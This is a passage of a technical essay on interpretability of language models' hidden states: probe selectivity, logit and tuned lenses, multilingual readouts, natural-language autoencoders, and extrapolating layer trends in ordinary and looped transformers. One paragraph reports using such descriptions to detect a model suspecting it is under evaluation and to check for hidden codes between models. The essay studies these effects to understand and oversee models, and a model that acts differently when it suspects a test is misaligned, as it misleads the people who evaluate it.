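The probes look equally good on the real tags. But the large probe's accuracy on the random tags shows that it could have learned almost anything, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

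This explanation also implies a weakness in the method, since control accuracy would depend on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same doubt. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but a different test indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so that a probe's complexity counts against it.

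A control task also has to allow the same shortcut that a probe might take on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still outperformed this control.

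Even a well-chosen control task detects memorising better than it detects reasoning. A decoder that can multiply two bits and do little else lacks the capacity to memorise thousands of random tags, so it would look highly selective even though it computes the XOR itself.

### What the tuned lens's training target leaves open

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens on the model's own outputs, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. They cite the work on control tasks as a reason for this choice.

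This is a good reply to the worry about extra facts, but what the model has learned includes everything stored in its later layers. If the link between Washington State and Olympia is stored in layer 25, a lens at layer 20 can learn the same link and output "Olympia" before the model has retrieved it. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the lens's matrix for a single layer has almost 17 million entries, which leaves room for many such links.

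Belrose and colleagues describe the training as distillation, in which one system learns to imitate another. Here a single matrix imitates all the remaining layers at once, which would explain why the intermediate step disappeared from the tuned lens's top readouts on the prompt about Mars.

Their causal tests, which checked that the lens and the model depend on the same features, don't rule this out. A lens that combined "capital" and "Washington State" into Olympia would pass, because the model also depends on those two features.

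### English words in the middle layers

A popular claim is that language models think in English and translate at the last moment. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur". The correct answer was 花, but the logit lens gave "flower" in the middle layers.

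The same pattern appeared in averages over many words and in all three sizes of the model. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, and the Chinese word's overtook it near the end. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to produce the final Chinese word would teach it to translate, and so "optimize away" any detour through English.

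Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the hidden states lined up with the unembedding's token directions. In the largest model, this measure stayed at around 20% of the value for a typical token until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30%. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore lay in directions that hardly affect the logit lens. Rather than conclude that Llama-2 thinks in English, they suggest that these layers work with concepts that are not words in any language but lie closer to English words because of the training data.

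The logit lens can only express a state in tokens, and the nearest token belongs to some language. Softmax can then turn a small difference in logits into a large difference in probability. If the concept of a flower gives "flower" a logit of 12 and 花 a logit of 9, the lens assigns 95% to English, although the state may not contain any English word.

Later work found that the amount of English varies between models. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also used the logit lens, and found the English detour least often in Aya-23-35B, a model built to be multilingual, and most often in Gemma-2-27b. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, treats such readings as suggestive rather than causal. The study could sort tokens only into English and non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters.

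#### Changing the language of the instrument

Stronger evidence for the sceptic comes from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave its Chinese name, 伦敦.

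The table shows how often two lenses disagreed about the top token on 80 prompts in Ministral-3-8B.

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two English, different texts | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese, different texts | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The last two rows show that the disagreement doesn't come from chance differences between text samples. For this kind of lens, the language of the readout is weak evidence about the language of the computation. The result doesn't directly explain the English words that Wendler and colleagues found, because the logit lens isn't fitted to a corpus.

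He, Shen and colleagues broke down the unembedding's row for each token into features that many tokens share. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens in Ministral, the same feature still contributed most to both choices in about 60% of cases. In the London example, a single feature dominated the scores for both names. In such cases, the readout's content can be attributed to the model with more confidence than its language can.

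#### Evidence from patching

Activation patching can test the English claim without a lens. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used it with translation prompts and found representations of concepts that don't depend on a particular language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for the layers at which an answer's language and content take effect. They copied the last hidden state from a prompt asking for an English translation into a prompt asking for a translation into another language.

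In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying in the state from an English sentence began to switch the output to English at around layers 15 and 16. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, as did an average over many sentences, so the switch didn't depend on content. Copying began to transfer content one layer later. On reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and mostly wrongly in another, copying the state from the successful run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With states from unrelated questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Switches to languages other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24. Two other models showed the same order.

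These results show that later layers act on the English in the middle layers, which counts against the view that it is only an artefact of the lens. But neither the patching nor the readouts show that the model thinks in English, in the sense of composing an answer in English and then translating it. The English signal came before the content and was the same for every sentence, so it looks more like a setting for the output language. The prompts that supplied the signal also asked for English, so it is unclear how strong the signal is when the model translates into Chinese.

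### Instruments that write sentences

Some newer methods use a second language model to describe a hidden state in sentences. This makes readouts easier to understand, but the second model can compute far more complicated functions of the hidden state than an XOR.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden state in place of a token and describes it in text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so invented details should help little. The reconstructions eventually accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

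The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training it on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases. A sceptic can easily object that the descriptions start out as one model's guesses about another.

The descriptions contain made-up details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. False claims were common, and further training didn't make them noticeably rarer.

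They looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones without the original text. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the two copies weren't passing information through a hidden code in the wording.

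These checks cover claims about the input text, where a reader can look up the right answer. A reader can't look up whether the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims with interventions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the hidden state, and let the model continue. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

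The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually chose an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random change to the state.

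Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions in which the model suspects it is being evaluated. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to make these descriptions less frequent, as expected if they reflect the model's suspicion. The method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers caution that the frequencies are useful for comparing conditions, but not for measuring how strongly the model suspects a test.

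They concede that the verbaliser could infer things that the hidden state doesn't encode. It receives only one state, not the whole text, which limits what it can infer, but it can also use the knowledge in its own weights. In one audit, the target model had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, and some descriptions named the study. The verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so the name could have come from its weights rather than the hidden state. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the model has learned about the study either way, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the model was processing at that token.

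*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents Concept Lens, a method that gives a model the prompt and a lens's top words and has it suggest longer concepts, such as "black hole" for a question whose answer is "event horizon". Because the model can easily guess these from the prompt alone, the method then derives a vector for each candidate and compares it with the original hidden state. It scored 36.6% at finding the intended concept when the Jacobian lens supplied the words and 54.5% when a different lens did, so the result still depended heavily on the choice of lens.

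### Evidence that a readout is the model's

A simple decoder can compute less of the result itself. If a linear decoder can read off an XOR, an earlier layer must have computed it. But a simple decoder may miss information stored in a more complicated form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) checked for this by repeating an analysis with a nonlinear probe, which did slightly better on some models and generally worse on others, so the linear probe had missed little.

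Agreement between lenses is better evidence about the hidden state if the lenses could have disagreed. The English and Chinese lenses were fitted to different texts, so the features they share are more likely to come from it. Two tuned lenses trained to match the same final output are less independent. Both might favour Olympia at layer 20 because both learned to predict that output.

An intervention can separate a forecast from a conclusion. In the Washington example, a researcher could remove the direction for Olympia at layer 20 and leave "capital" and "Washington State" in place. If the model then became much less likely to answer Olympia, its later layers must have been using something already present at layer 20. If the answer stayed the same, the model might not have retrieved the name by that layer, or later layers might have restored it. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that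 removing a single direction is not a test of necessity.

Qian and Scherrer found a similar ambiguity between closely related languages. In the later layers of Gemma, 50 features captured more than 90% of the average difference between states for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Yet copying the whole state from one prompt to the other changed the output language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% when nothing was copied. They replaced the state at only one token position, and the model may have taken the language from other positions. A decoder can therefore find a clear signal in a state even when replacing that state has almost no effect on the output.

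## Whether the trend across layers would continue

Extending a trend past the last layer makes sense only if the upper layers move the scores steadily in one direction and further layers would do the same. Real trajectories may be less straight than Olympia's in the invented Washington example. The process that produces them may also finish at the last layer, in which case even a perfectly straight trajectory would not be expected to continue.

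### How straight the trajectories are

The best evidence for a steady trend comes from He and colleagues, who designed DeLTa. They took the 50 tokens with the highest logits in the last layer, fitted a straight line to each token's logits from a chosen layer upwards, and calculated R², the share of the variation in the logits that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if the points lie exactly on the line and 0 if the line fits no better than a constant.

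In Llama-3.1-8B, the average R² reached about 0.9 near the last layer. When He and colleagues looked at each set of questions separately, lines fitted over the last four or five layers had an R² of around 0.8. Lines that started at lower layers fitted worse. In Llama's lower layers, R² tended to be below 0.6, and in some models it dipped around layer 20.

Part of the rise in R² near the top comes from the calculation itself. A line that starts at a higher layer has fewer points to fit, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. With three unrelated random numbers, the average R² is 0.5. Logits in neighbouring layers are related, so a fairer comparison is a score that changes by a random amount at each layer. Its average R² over three layers is about 0.63, even though it has no underlying trend. The choice of tokens probably raises R² too, since tokens that end with high logits are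 likely to have risen. Still, an R² of 0.8 over five layers is more than chance would usually produce, so some of the straightness is real.

Extrapolation also needs more than a straight line for each token, because softmax probabilities depend on the differences between tokens' logits. It would be more useful to measure how straight the gap between the leading tokens is across layers.

### Why a good fit doesn't justify going further

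Suppose Seattle's logit is 10 in every layer, while Olympia's starts at 4.5 in layer 28 and closes a fifth of its remaining distance to 9.5 with each further layer. Olympia then never overtakes Seattle, however many layers the model has. The table compares Olympia's curve with a straight line fitted to layers 28 to 32.

| Olympia's logit | Layer 28 | Layer 30 | Layer 32 | "Layer 34" | "Layer 36" |
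|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Fitted line | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.5 |

The line has an R² of 0.98, higher than for the real averages, yet by "layer 36" it puts Olympia ahead. Olympia is the correct answer to the question, but in this example the model would never give it. The only sign that the prediction is wrong is that Olympia's gains shrink from 1.0 to 0.5 per layer, which hardly lowers R².

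The error grows with distance. The line is only 0.3 too high half a layer past the end, which is as far as DeLTa extrapolates, but 2.4 too high five layers past the end. This may be one reason accuracy fell so quickly when Das and colleagues extrapolated further.

Fitting a trend to the layers a model has can't show whether the trend would continue past the last one, because that depends on what the upper layers are doing and whether another layer would keep doing it.

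### How much of the late change is formatting

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined the early readouts that DoLa subtracts from the final output. DoLa is supposed to pick a suitable early layer for each token, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it consistently picked the lowest layer available. This was layer 16 when choosing from the upper half of the model and layer 0 when choosing from the lower half.

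They then measured the entropy of the readouts on 1,000 trivia questions. They also tried skipping eight layers after the exit point and running the remaining top layers as usual.

| | Average entropy | Tokens shared with the full model's top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | 11.75 | 0.43 |
| Eight layers skipped, top layers kept | 2.27 | 15.50 |
| Full model | 1.37 | 25 |

The highest possible entropy for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76. The early readout, which used the unembedding alone, therefore spread its probability almost evenly over the entire vocabulary. Yet the top layers could turn the same kind of state into something close to the final prediction.

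A line from layer 16 to layer 32 would thus mostly measure the hidden state's conversion into the output format. That conversion has to be complete at layer 32, because the unembedding comes next, so there is no reason to expect another layer to continue it.

Yu and colleagues also used the model with skipped layers for contrastive decoding, in place of an early readout. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.2% with greedy decoding, 78.2% with DoLa and 81.4% with their method. A contrast can evidently improve answers without continuing a trend across layers, since a model with some of its middle layers missing isn't an earlier point on the full model's trajectory.

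Other work suggests that the hidden state becomes easier to read in later layers. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) nudged hidden states by equal amounts in different directions. Some directions affected the output far more than others, and the gap usually widened in later layers. In Claude models, the Jacobian lens likewise gave mostly next-token predictions in the last few layers.

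The last layers can make the prediction less certain, however. In the family-story experiments by Curth and colleagues, readouts began to give high probability to words such as "grandson" about two-thirds of the way up. The entropy fell over the following layers, then rose again near the end, and in almost all the models the family words lost some of their probability. Curth and colleagues suggest that the final layers may be correcting the model's confidence. A line fitted just before the entropy rose would have wrongly predicted that certainty would keep growing.

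### Whether the upper layers still reason

Extrapolation would be better supported if the upper layers still contributed to the reasoning, because another layer might then take it a step further. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested for such reasoning in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on school mathematics problems. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed.

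Skipping a layer changed the updates made by later layers a great deal if it was in the first half of the model, but little if it was in the second. The upper layers were still about as important as the others for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. They concluded that these layers refine the current prediction largely independently of one another, instead of computing results that other layers build on.

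If that is right, an extra layer would have no unfinished reasoning to continue. It could still adjust the probabilities, but by how much is hard to guess. The layers' updates, relative to the hidden state, became much smaller around the middle of the model and grew again in the last few layers.

Harder problems didn't seem to make the model rely more on higher layers either. Csordás and colleagues calculated how high in the model the influential layers were, and found no increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in a factual question. They used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small shift.

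Hu, Zhou and Zhang repeated part of this work in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), using 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family, including versions trained for long written reasoning. They looked for the layer at which updates stop erasing what is in the hidden state and start strengthening it. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, that layer was between 56% and 75% of the way up. The tasks ranged from completing everyday descriptions to competition mathematics. Models trained to reason at length apparently write more rather than use more layers for each token.

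Their other measures were less stable. For one small reasoning model, a measure based on the logit lens located the change at layer 1 on school mathematics and at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Different measures also place the important change at different layers. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, strengthening began at layer 43 on everyday descriptions, but the readout's top five tokens had little in common with the final top five until layer 61. That leaves only a handful of layers whose readouts resemble the output closely enough to make a line fitted through them very informative.

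Curth and colleagues suspect that averages over many tokens hid real differences. They tested models on questions with one-word answers and precisely controlled difficulty. Some larger models reached plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. The pattern was clearer when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the task. The fine-tuned models solved longer chains in later layers, and did worse on chains longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to use their full depth, leaving no spare layers for longer chains.

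Such a model is the most likely to need another layer. But the missing step would be a new computation, such as working out that a grandson's brother is also a grandson. Extending a straight line through the scores can't do that, because it can only raise words whose scores were already rising.

Wei and colleagues' work on early exit might suggest that upper layers do more than they used to, since most newer models could skip almost none of them. In Llama 2, the similarity between each layer's logits and the final logits rose early and smoothly. In Llama 3 and several Qwen models, it stayed modest for most of the depth and rose sharply near the end. Wei and colleagues also followed Pythia-12B through training. Early in training, similarity increased with depth in roughly a straight line, but by the end it followed a curve with a long, low stretch in the middle.

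One score for how well a model suits early exit combines similarity with the share of layers skipped. It fell from 0.52 for Llama 2 to 0.44 for Llama 3.3, but rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.51 for Qwen3, so newer models don't always score lower.

These results could mean that newer models do more of their reasoning in the upper layers, or that they convert the result into the output format later. Logit similarity can't distinguish these explanations, because it stays low until the unembedding can decode the state. The layer-skipping experiments favour the second explanation for Llama 3.1 70B. In either case, extrapolating a straight line from the sharp rise in the last few layers would be unreliable, because it would treat the steepest part of the trajectory as its normal rate.

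### When later readouts are less accurate

Extrapolation also assumes that the late trend leads towards better answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found conditions in which it leads towards worse ones. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a new case. In some prompts all the examples had correct labels, and in others the labels were consistently swapped.

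Readouts from the early layers were about equally accurate whether the prompt contained correct examples or swapped ones. The accuracies diverged at a particular depth, between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on nearly all the datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with swapped ones.

Halawi and colleagues removed different parts of GPT-J above layer 16 to find the cause. The table shows average accuracy on 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

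| Version of GPT-J | Swapped labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without late attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without late feed-forward networks only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention therefore causes nearly all of the loss, apparently by copying labels from earlier examples. The average loss was much smaller in two other models, 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX. Still, stopping early also helped in newer models. Llama2-7B did better at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 datasets.

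Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model internally represents the right answer but outputs the wrong one. But the late layers also produce what next-token training rewards, because if a text has swapped 40 labels, the 41st will probably be swapped too. An extrapolated output would move further towards the swapped label, which might accurately forecast a deeper model's output but would be a worse classification.

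Ranade (2026) argues in *TRACE* that layers can't be put in a fixed order of truthfulness. Ranade used the logit lens to score a set of possible answers at every layer. On one question, Qwen3-14B's readouts favoured the true answer at every layer until the last, which switched to "21 years old". On another, the true answer was strongest in the earliest layers and gradually weakened. On a third, about what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name, several wrong answers remained competitive throughout, and "catnip" finally scored higher than "cats can't ask".

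One example is less convincing. Its question is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. The readouts favoured "yes" until the final layers shifted to "not both drinks". Ranade treats "yes" as the correct answer, but a gin and tonic contains no tequila, so the final layers seem to have corrected a mistake.

Ranade built a method called TRACE on these observations. It chooses a correction based on the trajectory, and it raised accuracy for all 15 models on all three benchmarks. Ranade classifies nine of the models as having late layers that strengthen earlier evidence, and six as having late layers that move away from a more reliable earlier state. For those six, TRACE sometimes uses the readout at layer 0 when the last layer's prediction is uncertain.

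This fallback is odd because at layer 0 the hidden state holds only the latest token and no attention has taken place, so the scores can't reflect what the question asks. Where they beat the last layer's scores, the right answers must be recognisable from their wording alone. Gains from this part of the method are therefore weak evidence that early layers encoded the truth and later layers lost it. The readouts from middle layers are better evidence that truthfulness doesn't increase steadily with depth.

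### Three shapes of trajectory

What an extrapolated output means depends on whether the trajectory is converging, drifting or reversing.

A converging trajectory changes less and less towards the last layer. GPT-OSS-20B, whose logits settle early, comes close to this. More layers of the same kind would leave the output almost unchanged, so the best forecast is the output the model already gave. If extrapolating in a straight line gives a different answer, as it did for the curve with a ceiling, it is because the line overshoots.

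A drifting trajectory is still moving at a steady rate at the last layer. Extrapolating it estimates the output after one more step like the last few. Often that step would only make the model more certain of the same answer, because the top token's lead is growing. The answer changes only if another token is catching up, as Olympia does in the original Washington example. Even then, the estimate holds only for an added layer that behaves like the ones before it, and training gives the last layer a different function from the earlier ones.

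When a trajectory reverses direction, the extrapolated output depends on which layers the researcher includes. Suppose Olympia's lead over Seattle is −6, −3, 1, 2 and −1 in layers 28 to 32, so the model answers Seattle. A line fitted to all five layers puts Olympia 3.1 ahead at a hypothetical layer 33, while a line through the last two puts Seattle 4 ahead. Both lines follow the stated method, and the scores don't show which is right. Because the extrapolated output changes with the choice of layers, it can't be attributed to the model.

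A cautious method would check the trend's shape before extending it, much as Das and colleagues kept only tokens with a steady trend. But the check can't detect a reversal that happens after the layers it covers. In Ranade's example from Qwen3-14B, the true answer led until the last layer, so any window ending one layer earlier would have missed the switch.

### What would settle the question

The easiest test is to predict layers the model already has. A researcher could fit lines to the readouts of layers 24 to 28 of a 32-layer model, predict the readouts of layers 29 to 32, and compare them with the real ones. The predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming the readouts stay the same after layer 28. They should also rank the leading tokens correctly, since the average error can be small even when the top token is wrong. R² doesn't test prediction if the line was fitted to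 the same layers it is supposed to predict.

The tuned lens can partly predict the final output from lower layers, but only after training on real final outputs, and layer 33 has none. Success on the upper layers would therefore make extrapolation more plausible but wouldn't prove that it works, especially since only the last layer feeds directly into the unembedding.

A stronger test would be to train deeper models, with 32 and 36 layers, on the same text with everything else kept equal, and to repeat the training from several random starting points to see how much the answers vary by chance. If the trend continues, extrapolating from the shallower models should predict the deeper models' answers better than the shallower models' own outputs do.

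The most informative cases would be those where extrapolation changes a right answer into a wrong one, because two methods that both improve accuracy will often agree simply because both are right. If the deeper models made the same new mistakes more often than chance, that would be hard to explain unless extrapolation had captured something about the added layers.

Csordás and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one, and the final layers corresponded to each other. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers, in smaller steps. On this evidence, extrapolating a line past the shallower model's last layer would put the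 deeper model's extra layers in the wrong place.

The comparison isn't decisive, because the 14B model is also wider and has about nine times as many parameters. The maps compare hidden states, not answers, and they can match what the two models share while missing what makes the larger one better. A small unmatched part of the hidden state could change a close decision, such as the one between Seattle and Olympia.

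## What happens when a model is really run for longer

A researcher can repeat some of an ordinary model's layers, or give a looped model extra passes, and compare the real output of this longer computation with an extrapolated one.

### Repeating layers in an ordinary model

Chen and colleagues, who repeated middle layers in models that weren't trained for it, explain the results by treating the computation as movement along a curve. The hidden state x is a point, and a group of layers g moves it to a new point. The change is F(x) = g(x) − x, so one run through the group gives

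x + F(x)

This has the same form as a step of Euler's method, a standard way to follow a curve when only its direction at each point is known. The method takes a step in the current direction, computes the new direction and steps again. On this view, one run through the group is a single step of length 1.

Four runs take four such steps and end at about time 4 on the curve, but the later layers learned to work with states from time 1. Chen and colleagues therefore cover the original distance in K smaller steps:

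new x = x + (1/K) · F(x)

Suppose the hidden state is the single number 1, and F always equals half the current value. One run gives 1.5, and two full runs give 2.25. Two half-steps give 1.25 and then 1.56, which is closer than 1.5 to the curve's exact value at time 1, about 1.65. However, the later layers were trained on 1.5, and the half-steps move the state away from that value.

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of repetition on a tiny network whose middle state has only two numbers. The table shows the network's mean squared error.

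| | 2 repetitions | 8 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Full steps | 2.88 | 335 |
| Small steps | 0.36 | 1.04 |

The unmodified network's error was 0.015. Small steps gave much less error than full ones, but even two small steps made the error 24 times as large as the unmodified network's. Taking more steps increased the error, although it should follow the curve more closely. In this network, at least, the later layers seem to need the result of the single step they were trained with rather than the exact endpoint of the curve.

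Small steps did better in real language models. They raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, by 2.64 points to 59.79%. Running a group of layers four times with full steps lowered a smaller Qwen3 model's average on several tasks by 10.21 points. The size of the group also mattered. In Qwen3-1.7B, small steps through four middle layers raised the average on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but small steps through six layers lowered it by 0.82 points. Repeating the whole network cut the average from about 56% to 28%.

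Some of the reported gains may come from the choice of settings. Chen and colleagues describe their method as a fixed recipe but report searching about 720 combinations of settings, models and benchmarks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they fixed the settings in advance. In a suite of 19 tasks, the model's accuracy rose on eight benchmarks, by at most 1.14 points, and fell by 1.51 points on a set of hard science questions.

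### Extrapolating the hidden state

If the hidden state approaches a limit over repeated runs, a few early states might be enough to estimate that limit. Aitken's method does this separately for each number in the state. Given 0, 5 and 7.5, where each change is half the previous one, it returns the limit, 10. Chang and colleagues used a similar idea when they fitted the outputs of increasingly large models with curves that level off.

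Chen and colleagues tried Aitken's method on four middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B. They also tried Anderson acceleration, which estimates the limit from several recent states, and the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. The table gives average scores on the 16 tasks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 55.60 |
| Two half-steps | 56.11 |
| Heavy-ball, best setting | 56.00 |
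| Anderson, best setting | 55.15 |
| Aitken, best setting | 49.11 |
| Anderson, worst setting | 38.06 |

Aitken's method and Anderson acceleration did worse than the unmodified model at every setting. Chen and colleagues conclude that running the layers repeatedly doesn't bring the hidden state steadily closer to a limit, so these methods have no limit to estimate. Even a correct estimate might not have helped, because the later layers never received such a state in training. The test covered only one model and one group of layers, but it gives little support to extrapolating hidden states in ordinary transformers.

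### What extra passes change in a looped model

A model trained to loop learns to use the states its repeated passes produce. Ouro-1.4B, for example, sends the hidden state through all 24 layers four times, and was trained on its predictions after each pass. Huginn has two initial layers, a block of four layers that it normally runs 32 times, and two final layers. Its loop starts from random noise, and every pass also receives the output of the initial layers.

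Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, converted an ordinary model, OLMo-2-1B, into a looped one to see what the extra passes do. They continued training it while repeating its four middle layers a varying number of times, four on average. On school mathematics, the model scored 40.86% with one pass and 56.18% with four.

The top token stayed the same through all four passes at 95.6% of positions. Where it changed between the first and last pass, the final top token had already been in the top five after one pass in 99.4% of cases. The extra passes therefore mostly settle choices between leading candidates, such as Seattle and Olympia. Still, a change at 4.4% of positions would affect about nine tokens in a 200-token solution, and each can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

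The extra passes provide information that a single pass lacks. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen trained the repeated block to reproduce, in one pass, solutions that the model had written using four. They did not check whether the solutions were correct. After this training, the model scored 62.70% with four passes, up from the original 56.18%. When the solutions came from single-pass runs instead, it scored 59.29%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on the model's own text, but using four-pass solutions added another 3.41 percentage points.

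How much a model achieves in one pass depends on how many passes it was trained to make. A version trained with eight passes on average scored 22.59% after one pass and 56.33% after eight. Its final score was almost the same as the four-pass version's, but its first pass contributed much less to that score. We can therefore infer little about a model trained to make eight passes from a trend across the four-pass model's passes. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary transformers, where a deeper model seemed to spread the same kind of work over more layers.

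### Running past the training range

Yao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ARLoop*, designed a looped model in which each layer can draw selectively on earlier results. They tested, among other things, whether this would let a model benefit from more passes than it had made in training. Performance improved with more passes up to the training maximum, which was four in their variable-depth experiments, but no further. They note that other researchers had seen the same in Ouro and in Parcae, another looped model. Yao and colleagues conclude that making good use of passes within the training range and continuing to improve beyond it are separate problems.

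In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) investigated why longer runs fail. They trained small looped models to follow chains of relations through a made-up network of facts. With real facts, a two-step chain could go from Olympia to its state, Washington, and then to that state's largest city, Seattle. The models learned only from the final answers, on chains of up to 11 steps.

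These models could go somewhat further than they were trained to. In one design, the model keeps its current result at a fixed position and replaces it as it follows each relation. On chains of 14 steps, the logit lens showed the correct intermediate result at that position every time. Swapping in the state from another example made the model apply its own next relation to that example's result, so its later passes used the state the lens decoded.

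In the other design, intermediate results move along the sequence from one token position to the next. After additional passes, the logit lens still identified one early result correctly in 96.9% of cases. But when Liang and colleagues copied that state to a later position, the model could hardly use it for the next step. Its score for the correct next result was 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a freshly computed state. Adding a particular direction to the old state raised the score to 0.698. So a lens can show the right intermediate result after the model has lost the ability to use it, and a trend in the readouts would not reveal the problem.

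On much longer chains, the states themselves deteriorated. Given a 30-token input, the fixed-position model got 5.5% of the next steps right over a range just beyond its training. Copying in the corresponding state from a 20-token version of the same input raised this to 83.6%. The models also rarely recovered from mistakes. If each step has a 2% chance of a first error and no error is repaired, 80% of runs are still correct after 11 steps but only 55% after 30.

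A correct answer doesn't show that the model took every intended step. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model repeatedly multiplies a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. If the multiplier is 10 and the fixed number is 50, starting values of 3 and 8 both give 31, so a model can get the rest of the chain right without tracking which of the two it started from. On tasks that allow such shortcuts, the researchers found models that solved longer chains although many intermediate results were barely visible in the readouts.

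These experiments lengthened both the problems and the computation. A model that has already solved its problem might gain nothing from more passes, and Liang and colleagues cite work in which too many passes made correct predictions wrong.

### LoopCD

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, extrapolate from the passes a looped model has already made. Their method, LoopCD, moves the final hidden state further away from the state after the first pass:

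h′ = h(R) + w · (h(R) − h(1))

Here R is the number of passes and w sets the strength. The new state h′ then goes through any layers after the loop and the unembedding. Another version does the same with logits:

z′ = z(R) + w · (z(R) − z(1))

This is the straight-line extrapolation of Sharma and colleagues, applied to passes instead of layers. For a model run for R passes, it reaches virtual pass R + w · (R − 1). With w = 0.5, Ouro's 4 passes become 5.5 and Huginn's 32 become 47.5.

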